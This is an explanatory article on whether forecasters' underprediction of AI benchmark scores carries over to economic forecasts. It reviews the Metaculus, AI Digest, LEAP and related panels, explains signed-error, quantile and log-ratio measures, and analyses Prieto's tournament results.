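# Whether forecasters' errors on AI benchmark questions predict their errors on economic questions

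## The question and the forecasts that bear on it

People who forecast AI progress answer two broad kinds of question. Some are about what AI systems will be able to do, usually measured by a score on a standard test (a benchmark). Others are about economic outcomes, such as how much AI companies will earn, how much of the working day people will spend with AI tools, and how fast national economies will grow. Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores. It is less clear whether the same forecasters also underestimate economic outcomes, because two published comparisons found opposite results. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores and slightly overestimated economic indicators. In a later survey about 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation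 that tracks trends in AI, found that the median forecaster was nearly right on most benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies reached.

Forecasts of economic transformation may take decades to check, while many forecasts of AI benchmark scores can be checked within a year or two. People deciding how far to trust the economic forecasts will therefore look to the benchmark forecasts, but this helps only if forecasters' errors on the two are correlated.

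### Benchmarks, panels and resolved questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. FrontierMath, for example, consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. The research group METR instead reports a "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured in hours of human expert work, that a system completes at a given success rate. A benchmark question asks what score the best system will reach by some date, or when a system will first pass a stated test of ability, such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tasks in a benchmark sometimes change. The maintainers of OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, changed most of its tasks in a single update, so a forecast made before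 the update may not concern quite the same test as a score from after it.

In a forecasting tournament, participants attach probabilities or numerical ranges to many questions, and the organisers score them against what happens, often with prize money. An expert panel is more like a repeated survey of people the organisers have chosen. The largest one on this subject is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts receive five or six questions roughly every month and earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, with further prizes for accuracy. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened its survey about 2025 to anyone and recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. The errors in that survey therefore come from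 an unusually bullish group, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. Most of those on LEAP earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. It is unclear how much of their record in geopolitics carries over to AI. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject. On LEAP they are computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers, and the forecasts of these four groups are hard to tell apart.

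A question resolves when its outcome is known and the organisers can score the forecasts, using criteria they wrote beforehand. Sometimes a question can't be resolved. For example, the AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category, so the forecasts could not be scored. "Underprediction" means that events moved further or faster than forecast.

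Benchmark questions can resolve very quickly. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert and the median superforecaster both expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to be about three and a half hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

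### Four layers of economic question

Economic questions range from how much investors put into start-ups to how fast whole countries grow. It helps to sort them into four layers by how far the quantity is from the AI companies themselves. The panels use other categories. Prieto separated computing hardware from economic indicators, and Murphy and colleagues sort their questions into inputs, capabilities, adoption, impacts and broad scenarios.

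The closest questions are about inputs, meaning spending on computing and on everything else needed to build and run AI systems. LEAP, for example, asked how much global private investment in AI Our World in Data will report for 2030. The figure for 2024 was $130 billion, and the median expert expected $260 billion for 2030. The series covers only certain private equity deals and probably misses companies' internal research budgets and data center construction, so actual spending could rise sharply while the figure used for scoring changed little. LEAP has also asked about a physical input, the total capacity of very large data centers in gigawatts.

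The next layer is the revenue and valuations of AI companies. The AI Digest asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above revenue for the calendar year. Valuations differ from revenue because a company's market price already includes investors' forecast of its future. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a LEAP question about the value of top AI companies per employee, which was $14.2 million at the time.

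Another layer of forecasts concerns the use of AI at work and its effect on productivity there. The median LEAP expert predicted that people will do 18% of all US work hours with the help of generative AI in 2030. The starting point of this forecast is uncertain. Respondents saw a baseline of 2% from an early version of an academic paper, but a later version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. A forecaster who reasoned carefully from the baseline could therefore be off by a factor of two or three because of the baseline alone.

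National aggregates are farthest out: economic growth, economy-wide productivity, and labor force participation, which is the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one. One example question is how fast US gross domestic product (GDP) will be growing per year by 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put questions of this kind to economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. The median growth forecast was 2.5% in every group, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters. Because AI is one of many influences on growth, a recession could make a forecaster who was right about AI look too optimistic, and a boom with some other cause could make the same forecaster look too pessimistic.

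### From benchmark errors to economic forecasts

The inference that people are tempted to draw from the benchmark record can be set out in premises.

- **P1:** Forecasters underpredict on benchmark questions.
- **P2:** The cause is a trait of the forecasters, such as a general reluctance to expect fast change, and this trait also governs their economic forecasts.
- **Conclusion:** We should move their forecasts of economic transformation to earlier dates.

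Most of the record supports P1, with the AI Digest survey as the main exception. But P1 is a claim about test scores. Even if it held everywhere, it would imply nothing about revenue or growth without the further claim of a shared cause.

Two forecasters can make the same error on a benchmark for different reasons, and not every reason bears on their economic forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expected AI systems to score 40% on a test and they scored 80%. If she was wrong because she expects every technology to move slowly, her growth forecast probably needs raising too. But she may instead have misjudged something about the test. Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, was the only benchmark in the AI Digest survey on which the median forecast fell far short. Epoch AI's reading of the written explanations suggests one reason, which is that many respondents thought companies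 would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skill. A mistake about what companies will publicize gives no reason to revise a forecast of GDP.

Forecasters can also agree on how AI will score on benchmarks but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that AI able to do all human work is several decades off, while Lifland expects it much sooner. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how good a guide they think benchmarks are to progress towards such systems. Someone in Erdil's position could therefore raise all his benchmark forecasts without changing his economic ones.

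Karger and colleagues have evidence that this pattern is not limited to two people. They broke down their experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects and found that it came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less from beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. If that is right, correcting an expert's view of the pace of progress would leave most of the disagreement in place. But the breakdown only explains why experts differ from one another, so it would not reveal a mistaken view of the pace that the whole panel shared.

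People also draw this inference in the other direction. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project noted that respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmark scores and that their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. The group wrote that this "would naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for 2030. The qualifier "naively" is warranted, because good benchmark forecasts support such a date only if the same judgment produced both, which is P2 with the sign reversed.

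Even if P2 is true, the argument supports only the conclusion "earlier", not how much earlier. The difference could be one year or twenty, depending on how strongly economic outcomes respond to capabilities.

### Three rival hypotheses

One view is that underprediction is a general trait. If forecasters are slow to believe in rapid change, their forecasts should be too low on benchmark questions and on economic questions in all four layers, and the individuals who underpredict benchmarks the most should also underpredict revenue and growth the most. P2 depends on this hypothesis. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, comes close to this view. He argues that nearly everyone expected AI to advance too slowly, and cites company revenue and the use of AI at work as well as benchmarks.

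A rival view is that the error is specific to benchmark questions, because tests have peculiarities that economies lack. For instance, companies tune their models to do well on prominent tests. If this view is right, errors on economic questions should scatter around zero, and a forecaster's errors on benchmarks should not help predict their errors on revenue. Prieto's result roughly fits this pattern. Such a narrow bias would not be odd. EconoTimes (2026), in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, reported on an analysis of about a million questions in which crowd forecasts were generally accurate but biased in particular areas.

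The remaining hypothesis is that the error differs between levels of the economy, such as company revenue and national growth. A panel might greatly underestimate revenue and still be right about growth, because a few companies can earn a lot of money long before the effect shows in national statistics. Todd's tally fits this hypothesis better than his title does. Revenue and the use of AI at work exceeded the forecasts, but he and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared.

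Underpredicted revenue is weak evidence for a general trait because the layer hypothesis is equally compatible with it. The two hypotheses differ on national aggregates, where a general trait implies that today's forecasts are too low, but questions about those aggregates take the longest to resolve.

None of the three explanations fully solves the puzzle. A general trait should produce both errors together, but each of the two comparisons shows one without the other. Sorting by layer does not solve it either. The economic indicators in the Metaculus tournament included the market value of certain technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500, which puts them in the same layer as the AI Digest's revenue question. Revenue and valuations may need separate treatment, or the date may matter more, since most of the Metaculus questions came due before the release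 of ChatGPT or soon after it. The forecasters were also different people.

### The panels

Five sets of forecasts bear on the choice between these hypotheses. The one not yet described comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Its AI benchmark questions have begun to resolve. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists 2030 as the resolution date for its questions on US spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP from software. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the dates and group sizes for the survey by Karger and colleagues.

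Nearly all the questions in the AI Digest survey have answers, but the survey contained only one question about money. The survey that covers national economies most fully has forecasts for 5 and 25 years ahead.

| Panel | Date of forecasts | Participants | Kinds of question | What has resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament (Prieto) | Commissioned in 2019 | Metaculus users, 25 to 100 per question | Benchmarks, computing hardware, counts of research papers, economic indicators | 69 of 111 questions by June 2023 |
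| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Forecasting Research Institute) | June to October 2022 | 169 superforecasters and domain experts | AI benchmarks, other global risks, some economic questions | 38 of 172 questions by mid-2025; the economic questions named above fall due in 2030 |
| AI Digest 2025 survey (Epoch AI) | Around the start of 2025 | 421 volunteers | Five benchmarks, four risk ratings, company revenue, public concern | All but one risk rating |
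| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy and colleagues) | Monthly since June 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public in the first three surveys | Benchmarks and all four economic layers | Some questions about the end of 2025; AI systems have already passed several forecasts for 2026 |
| Survey on the US economy (Karger and colleagues) | October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public | AI progress, growth, labor force participation, with conditional forecasts for rapid AI progress | None of the long-range forecasts |

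## How to measure whether two kinds of forecasting error go together

Benchmark forecasts are usually percentage scores or dates, while economic forecasts may be in dollars, hours of work or percent per year. To compare a panel's errors on the two, an analyst needs a measure that works in any unit and keeps the direction of the error, which the standard scoring rules for forecasts leave out.

### Direction and size

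The signed error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, with the sign reversed where needed so that a positive value always means more AI progress, or a larger economic effect, than the forecaster expected. A forecaster's bias is the average of these signed errors over many questions, while accuracy depends only on the size of the errors.

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions. It equals (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *ForecastBench*). The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected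 score by reporting the probability they believe.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that some AI system will score above 80% on a test by December, and a 70% chance that AI companies' combined revenue will pass $100 billion. The system does score above 80%, and revenue falls short. Her Brier score is 0.49 on both questions and her log score is −1.20 on both. But her signed errors are +0.7 and −0.7, because she underestimated the system and overestimated the revenue. Comparing only her accuracy scores would miss this difference, and averaging her signed errors would give zero, as if she had no bias.

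Forecasters can also share a bias but differ in accuracy. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI models forecast 1,499 questions about late 2025. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened, so every model's forecasts were too high on average. Their accuracy still differed, with Brier scores from 0.134 to 0.179. *Bias, Information, Noise*, which draws on four years of forecasting tournaments, treats bias as one component of accuracy alongside random scatter and the use of relevant information.

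A lack of bias also doesn't imply skill. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of two rain forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days, and the other forecasts 50% every day. Neither is biased, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Evidence that good forecasters in one field are good in another is therefore not evidence that their biases carry over.

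### Putting errors on one scale

On some questions, a lower number means faster progress. If the median forecast is that an AI system will first pass a test in 2030, and one passes in 2027, the outcome minus the forecast is −3. The analyst reverses the sign, a step called reverse-coding, so that the error counts as three years of underpredicted progress. The same applies to prices. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they overpredicted progress in that technology while underpredicting it on AI benchmarks.

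For some economic quantities, it is unclear whether a rise or a fall indicates a larger effect of AI. Someone who expects machines to displace workers would see a fall in labor force participation as a large effect, but another forecaster might expect AI to raise wages and draw people into work. The analyst has to choose a direction before the outcome is known so that the result doesn't influence the choice.

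#### Quantile position

If forecasters give a range of values with probabilities, the most general measure is the quantile position. Let F(x) be the probability that a forecaster gave to values up to x, and let y be the outcome. The quantile position is then

u = F(y),

the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below what happened. A value of 0.5 means the outcome fell at the forecaster's median, and a value near 1 means it was surprisingly high. On a reverse-coded question, 1 − u replaces u.

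Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that the best score on a test will be below 60% and a 90% chance that it will be below 70%. The score turns out to be 65%, halfway between, so u is about 0.83. He also gives a 75% chance that a company's revenue will be below $40 billion and a 90% chance that it will be below $60 billion. Revenue turns out to be $50 billion, so u is again about 0.83. He was equally surprised by both results, though one error is in percentage points and the other in dollars.

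If a forecaster's probabilities are right on average, the outcomes' positions within the forecasts should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, positions pile up at both ends if the forecaster's ranges are too narrow and in the middle if they are too wide, while a consistent lean to one side indicates bias. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) converts the position, F(y), into a bias measure, 1 − 2F(y), which runs from −1 (the whole forecast lay below the outcome) to 1 (the whole forecast lay above it). Prieto used quantile positions to look for bias in the Metaculus tournament.

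The measure can mistake overconfidence for a tendency to predict too low. Two forecasters may both give a median of 50% for a test score that turns out to be 65%. The one with a narrow range may get a position of 0.99 and the one with a wide range 0.65, though their medians missed by the same amount. If outcomes are surprisingly high on both benchmark and economic questions, people who habitually give narrow ranges will have extreme positions on both and look like consistent underpredictors, when their real habit is overconfidence. Comparing the errors of their medians as well would help reveal the difference.

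#### Log ratios

Many published forecasts are single numbers, which have no quantile position. For a quantity that grows by multiples, such as company revenue, the natural measure is the log-ratio error:

log-ratio error = ln(outcome ÷ forecast).

Suppose a company earns $40 billion, when one forecaster had expected $20 billion and another $80 billion (these figures are also invented). Both were wrong by a factor of two. In dollars, their signed errors are +20 billion and −40 billion, which average to −10 billion, so the pair seem to have overpredicted. Their log-ratio errors are +0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) prove that if two forecasters misjudge an epidemic's growth rate by the same amount in opposite directions, the one who guessed too low has the smaller error in raw units. Epidemics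 also grow by multiples, so dollar errors tend to understate underprediction of a fast-growing industry.

The log-ratio error also equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. An error of 0.69 over two years means the forecaster misjudged growth by about 0.35 a year. Dividing by the number of years makes short and long forecasts comparable. Small log-ratio errors are close to ordinary percentage errors.

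#### Test scores and growth rates

Log ratios work badly for benchmark scores because scores have a ceiling. Someone who forecasts 80% can't underpredict by more than 20 points, whereas revenue can exceed a forecast by any amount. The log ratio also depends on whether one counts right or wrong answers. If the forecast is 90% and the outcome is 95%, the log ratio is only 0.05 for right answers, but it is −0.69 for wrong answers because the system made half as many mistakes as forecast.

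One solution is to convert the forecast and actual scores into log odds, ln(s ÷ (100 − s)) for a score of s%, and take the difference. Log odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, and the error is the same size whether the score counts right answers or wrong ones. Log odds become infinite at a perfect score, so the analyst needs to cap them.

For national growth, the error can be the difference between the forecast and the outcome in percentage points. A logarithm is unnecessary because a growth rate is already a proportional change. Growth can also be negative, in which case the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome may not exist. The forecasts and outcomes in this table are invented.

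| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Measure | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test | 40% | 80% | Difference in log odds | +1.79 |
| Year an AI system first passes a test | 2030 | 2027 | Difference, reverse-coded | +3 years |
| Annualized revenue | $20 billion | $40 billion | Log ratio | +0.69 |
| GDP growth per year | 2.5% | 2.0% | Difference | −0.5 percentage points |

The signs in the last column are comparable, but the sizes are not. To compare sizes, an analyst can use quantile positions or divide each error by the typical spread of forecasts on that question.

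The scale used to score forecasts can change the conclusion. In a 2023 paper, Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a logarithmic scale. The ranking of the forecasting models changed, and missing the start of an upswing was penalized more heavily. In a post on comparing track records, Metaculus recommends committing to a scoring method before collecting any data, because someone who knows the results can usually find a method that supports the answer they prefer.

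### Two tests that are easy to confuse

Errors on benchmark questions and economic questions can go together in two senses. At the panel level, the test is whether a group's median forecast errs in the same direction on both kinds of question. At the forecaster level, the test is whether people who underpredict benchmarks more than their peers do also underpredict economic quantities more.

A simple model shows why a panel can pass one test and fail the other. Write the signed error of person i on question q, once all errors are on a common scale, as

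error = C + P + I + S + e.

C is the category effect, the error that the whole panel tends to make on that kind of question. P is the person effect, how much more or less this person underpredicts on all questions than the rest of the panel does. I is the person-by-category effect, as when someone's forecasts are unusually low only on benchmarks or only on economic questions. S is a shock that affects a group of related questions, such as an unexpected breakthrough, and e is the remaining error. The panel-level test depends on whether C has the same sign in both categories, and the forecaster-level test on how large P is compared with I.

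In the invented example below, four people answer both benchmark and economic questions. Each person's benchmark error is the same in both cases, but their economic errors differ.

| | Benchmark error | Economic error, case A | Economic error, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Ben | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Carla | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Dev | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Median | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.25 |
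| Correlation with benchmark error | | 0 | 1 |

In case A the panel passes the panel-level test and fails the forecaster-level test. Everyone underpredicted both kinds of question, which is a reason to raise the panel's next economic forecasts, but not to raise Ana's more than Dev's. In case B the panel fails the panel-level test and passes the forecaster-level test. It underpredicted benchmarks and overpredicted the economy, but the four forecasters rank in the same order on both, from lowest forecasts to highest. Ana forecasts low in general, so she was the least accurate of the four on benchmarks and the most accurate on the economy.

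If forecasting error is a general trait, a panel passes both tests, and if the error is specific to benchmarks, the panel passes neither. Under the layer hypothesis, each layer of the economy has its own C.

All panel members' forecasts on a question are compared with the same outcome, so the difference between two people's signed errors is the difference between their forecasts. When errors are measured as differences or log ratios, the forecaster-level test therefore checks whether people with lower benchmark forecasts than their peers also have lower economic forecasts. An analyst can run this test before any question resolves, but it can't show whether the low forecasters were wrong.

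An analyst comparing people who answered different questions has to adjust for differences between the questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does this for Brier scores by subtracting the score of the crowd's median forecast on the same question. The same subtraction works for signed errors. Random noise is harder to remove, and it pulls correlations towards zero. If half of the variation in people's average errors is noise in each category, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. A weak correlation from a short survey is therefore poor evidence against a personal trait that affects both kinds of error.

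The panel-level test has the opposite weakness. It needs outcomes, and with only one survey it can't separate the category effect C from the shock S. If a new training method appears a month after a survey closes, every benchmark forecast in the survey will look too low, even if the panel had no lasting tendency to forecast low. *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data* (Davies and Lahiri, 1995) deals with a similar problem in surveys of economic forecasters. Its method separates unforeseeable shocks from individuals' own errors, but it uses forecasts by many people, for many target years and at several distances in time, which one round of one survey doesn't provide.

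### How much evidence a few questions give

Scores on different AI benchmarks largely share one cause, since a stronger model tends to raise mathematics, coding and science scores together. If five scores exceed their forecasts in one year, those five errors may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

The effective sample size expresses this as a number. Suppose a survey has n questions whose errors vary equally, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times the variance of a single error. With independent questions it would be 1 ÷ n times that variance. So the n related questions are worth as much as

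n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five questions correlated at 0.8 count as 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which here is 1.25.

If a panel has no bias, each outcome has an even chance of landing above the panel's median forecast for it. If five outcomes are independent, all five will land above their medians only about 3% of the time, so that result would be fairly strong evidence of underprediction. It would be much weaker evidence if the outcomes always move together, because all five would then land above their medians half the time.

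The formula applies to forecasters as well as questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three AI models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. It puts the typical correlation between people in a crowd at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, the 339 experts on LEAP would be worth about five independent forecasters. A large panel can therefore estimate what experts believe much more precisely than how wrong they tend to be.

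Nobody knows the true value of r for most sets of questions. Metaculus gives the example of 15 questions, each asking whether a different country would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. The 15 questions would count as one if their outcomes were perfectly correlated, but in reality they count for somewhat more. Metaculus proposed weighting each question in a group of N logically related questions by log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1), so that three such questions count as 1.5 in total. It concedes that such weights are partly subjective, but they can matter a lot. When Metaculus applied them, one AI forecaster that had answered more than 100 questions fell from 18th place to 36th.

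Economic questions share causes too. *ForecastBench* mentions the strong link between a record high for the stock market and a recession. A bigger problem is that benchmark and economic questions may share a cause. A single breakthrough could raise both test scores and company revenue in the same year, and the panel would then pass the panel-level test because of that one event.

Adding more questions to the same survey won't fix this. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new resolution dates, so that no single event affects every period. By that standard, three surveys from different years are better than one survey with three times as many questions. The usual significance tests won't fix it either. For most applied work, Bosse and colleagues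 advise in their 2022 guide against formal tests of whether quantile positions are evenly spread, because correlated errors make those tests unreliable.

### Which questions and which people

Organisers tend to ask about things that are changing quickly, because a test that AI systems already ace or a company with flat revenue makes a dull question. If a survey's questions are mostly about fast-moving quantities, forecasters' errors on them are a poor guide to their errors on slower ones. *ForecastBench* partly avoids this problem by sampling at random from a bank of several thousand questions. Random sampling is harder for the economic effects of AI, where there are far fewer series to choose from.

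The timing of resolution can also make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose a panel forecasts when AI systems will pass each of ten tests, with a median of 2030 for all of them. An analyst who checks in 2028 can score only the tests that systems have already passed, and systems will have passed all of those earlier than the panel's median. Paleka and colleagues found the same problem in a collection of questions that had resolved by January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. They recommend keeping only questions that could have resolved to any of their possible answers by the time of scoring.

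This problem affects benchmark questions more than economic ones. A question about when a system will pass a test can resolve early, but a question about GDP growth in 2030 can't resolve before 2030. Early scoring could therefore make the panel appear to underpredict on benchmark questions but not on economic ones, even if it was equally biased on both or not biased at all.

Who is on the panel also affects the results. LEAP's superforecasters come from the IARPA tournament and from the company Good Judgment, which certifies a few participants in its open tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Both routes select for accuracy on past questions. If the right answer to most of those questions was that little would change, they may also have selected people who are slow to expect change. A panel-level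 bias would then partly reflect how organisers recruit, and might not hold for forecasters in general. If selection leaves a panel of people who think alike, the differences between them will be mostly noise, and the forecaster-level correlation will be low even if it is high in the wider population. Dropout from a long-running panel makes both problems worse if the people who leave differ from those who stay.

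Even with well-chosen questions and people, one large surprise doesn't show that a forecast was unreasonable. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will still see an outcome above her 90th percentile one time in ten. Bosse and colleagues (2026) explain that the right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but we observe only one outcome. It takes roughly 80 to 100 independent questions to tell whether events that someone rates at 70% happen 70% of the time rather than 60%.

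## The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The first direct comparison of forecasters' errors on benchmark and economic questions comes from a tournament that began almost two years before ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts in 2019. Metaculus users made them between December 2020 and April 2021, in three overlapping rounds with horizons of about 6, 12 and 24 months.

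Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists $50,000 in prizes, including $6,500 for essays. To qualify for a round's prizes, participants had to forecast on every question in it. People competing for the money therefore answered both benchmark and economic questions, so a difference between the two kinds of error is unlikely to come from different people answering them. The published analysis covers only the crowd's combined forecasts, which allows the panel-level test but not the forecaster-level one. Incentives in the longest round are unclear because the rules offered a prize for it, but Metaculus notified participants that questions running beyond mid-February 2022 would not count.

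### Four categories of question

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto published his analysis of them the following month. For each one, he used Metaculus's weighted combination of the forecasts when the question closed. The questions fell into four categories.

- **Benchmarks (32 questions).** Most concerned the record score on a test of image recognition or language. For example, what would the best score be in June 2021 on COCO, a test of locating objects in photographs?
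- **Computing power (10 questions).** These included the total speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the graphics performance a buyer could get per dollar, and the amount of computation in the largest AI training run.
- **Numbers of papers (17 questions).** Forecasters estimated how many new papers researchers would post online in fields such as computer vision over a set period.
- **Economic indicators (10 questions).** Five were about the stock market: the market value of Alphabet (Google's parent company), the price of a fund of technology shares on two dates, and the weight of information technology and communications in the S&P 500, also on two dates. The other five covered software's share of US GDP, semiconductor production and the automation of US occupations.

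None of the economic questions was about the revenue of an AI company.

### Opposite errors that cancelled out

Prieto first checked whether the quantile positions of all 69 outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should without bias. He used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of positions at or below each value u with u itself, the share that an even spread would give. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

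D = max |Fₙ(u) − u|,

where Fₙ(u) is the observed share. With 69 independent questions, D would have to exceed about 0.16 to reject an even spread at the 5% level. It was about 0.13, so the pooled forecasts gave no evidence of bias.

The categories looked quite different from one another.

| Category | Average quantile position | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.74 |
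| Computing power | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.40 |
| Numbers of papers | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| Economic indicators | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.54 |

Forecasters underpredicted benchmark scores and overpredicted computing power and numbers of papers. They also leaned towards overprediction on economic indicators, but the interval around the economic average includes 0.5, the average expected from unbiased forecasts. The economic average was as far below 0.5 as the benchmark average was above it, although Prieto calls the economic overprediction slight. The evidence for economic overprediction is weaker than for benchmark underprediction because there were only ten economic questions.

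He then ran a regression with benchmarks as the baseline, which estimates how far each other category's average lies from the benchmark average:

position = 0.63 − 0.26E − 0.39C − 0.40P + error.

E, C and P are 1 for questions about economics, computing power and papers, respectively, and 0 otherwise. All three differences were significant (p < 0.01).

Economic forecasts differed significantly from benchmark forecasts but not from 0.5, because the economic average was much farther from the benchmark average than from 0.5. It was 0.13 below 0.5, with a standard error of 0.07, and a gap that size could be chance. It was 0.26 below the benchmark average. The standard error of that difference is only about 0.09, because independent errors partly offset each other (√(0.055² + 0.072²) ≈ 0.09), so the gap is nearly three standard errors.

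By the same arithmetic, the two confidence intervals can overlap, as they do by 2 percentage points, even when the difference is significant. A gap of about 0.20 is enough for significance, but the intervals would separate only if the gap exceeded the sum of their half-widths, about 0.28. Prieto nevertheless added a note that economics was perhaps an exception to the significant differences.

That caution was sensible, because all these tests assume the questions are independent. But the 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 measures of performance, and the ten economic questions covered six series. Two economic questions, on Alphabet and the technology fund in February 2023, also account for most of the overprediction. Without them, the economic average rises to 0.46, and the p-value for the difference from benchmarks rises to about 0.1 in the same regression.

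### Short and long forecasts

Prieto found that accuracy, measured by the log score, did not change with the length of the forecast, but the direction of the errors did. This table gives the average quantile position in each round, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Round | Benchmarks | Economic indicators |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 months ahead | 0.77 (11) | 0.52 (4) |
| About 12 months ahead | 0.65 (10) | 0.47 (3) |
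| About 24 months ahead | 0.47 (11) | 0.08 (3) |

The crowd underpredicted benchmarks over six months and a year, but not over two years. Its economic forecasts were close to unbiased in the first two rounds and much too high in the third. These economic averages are rough because each round had so few economic questions, and the third round's average depends heavily on the stock market in one month. Still, benchmark results were higher relative to forecasts than economic results were in every round, and the crowd never clearly underpredicted both in the same round. This counts against the hypothesis that underprediction is a general trait.

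A record score can't fall, and some forecasters seem to have expected records to stand. Narrow forecasts around the current record produce a high quantile position whenever a better system appears, but not an equally low one when none does. High positions therefore aren't enough to show that the crowd had a lasting bias about benchmarks. On COCO, the middle half of the crowd's probability for June 2021 lay between 57.3 and 57.6. The record was 58.7, which gave a quantile position of 0.97 for a miss of little more than one point. If nobody had beaten the record, the position would have been near the middle.

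Forecasters expected more improvement over two years, but sometimes it didn't happen. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, was 90.94% in June 2021. The median forecast for February 2023 was 91.85%, but the record hadn't changed by then. Researchers may have moved on to harder tests, in which case the unchanged record is weak evidence of how fast AI was improving.

### Share prices as economic indicators

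Metaculus' *What will the price of IGM be, on 2023-02-14, in 2019 USD?* (2021) gives a community forecast of $476 for a share in the technology fund. The actual price was $281, about 41% lower. That price fell at the 0.04 quantile of the forecast, about as extreme as the COCO result, though the percentage error was much larger.

A share price is an estimate of a company's future profits, discounted because they arrive later. Suppose investors expect $100 in ten years. At an interest rate of 2% they would pay 100 ÷ 1.02¹⁰, or about $82, for it today. At 5% they would pay about $61, a quarter less, even though the expected profits haven't changed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology shares slumped, so forecasters who were right about AI could still have misjudged the fund.

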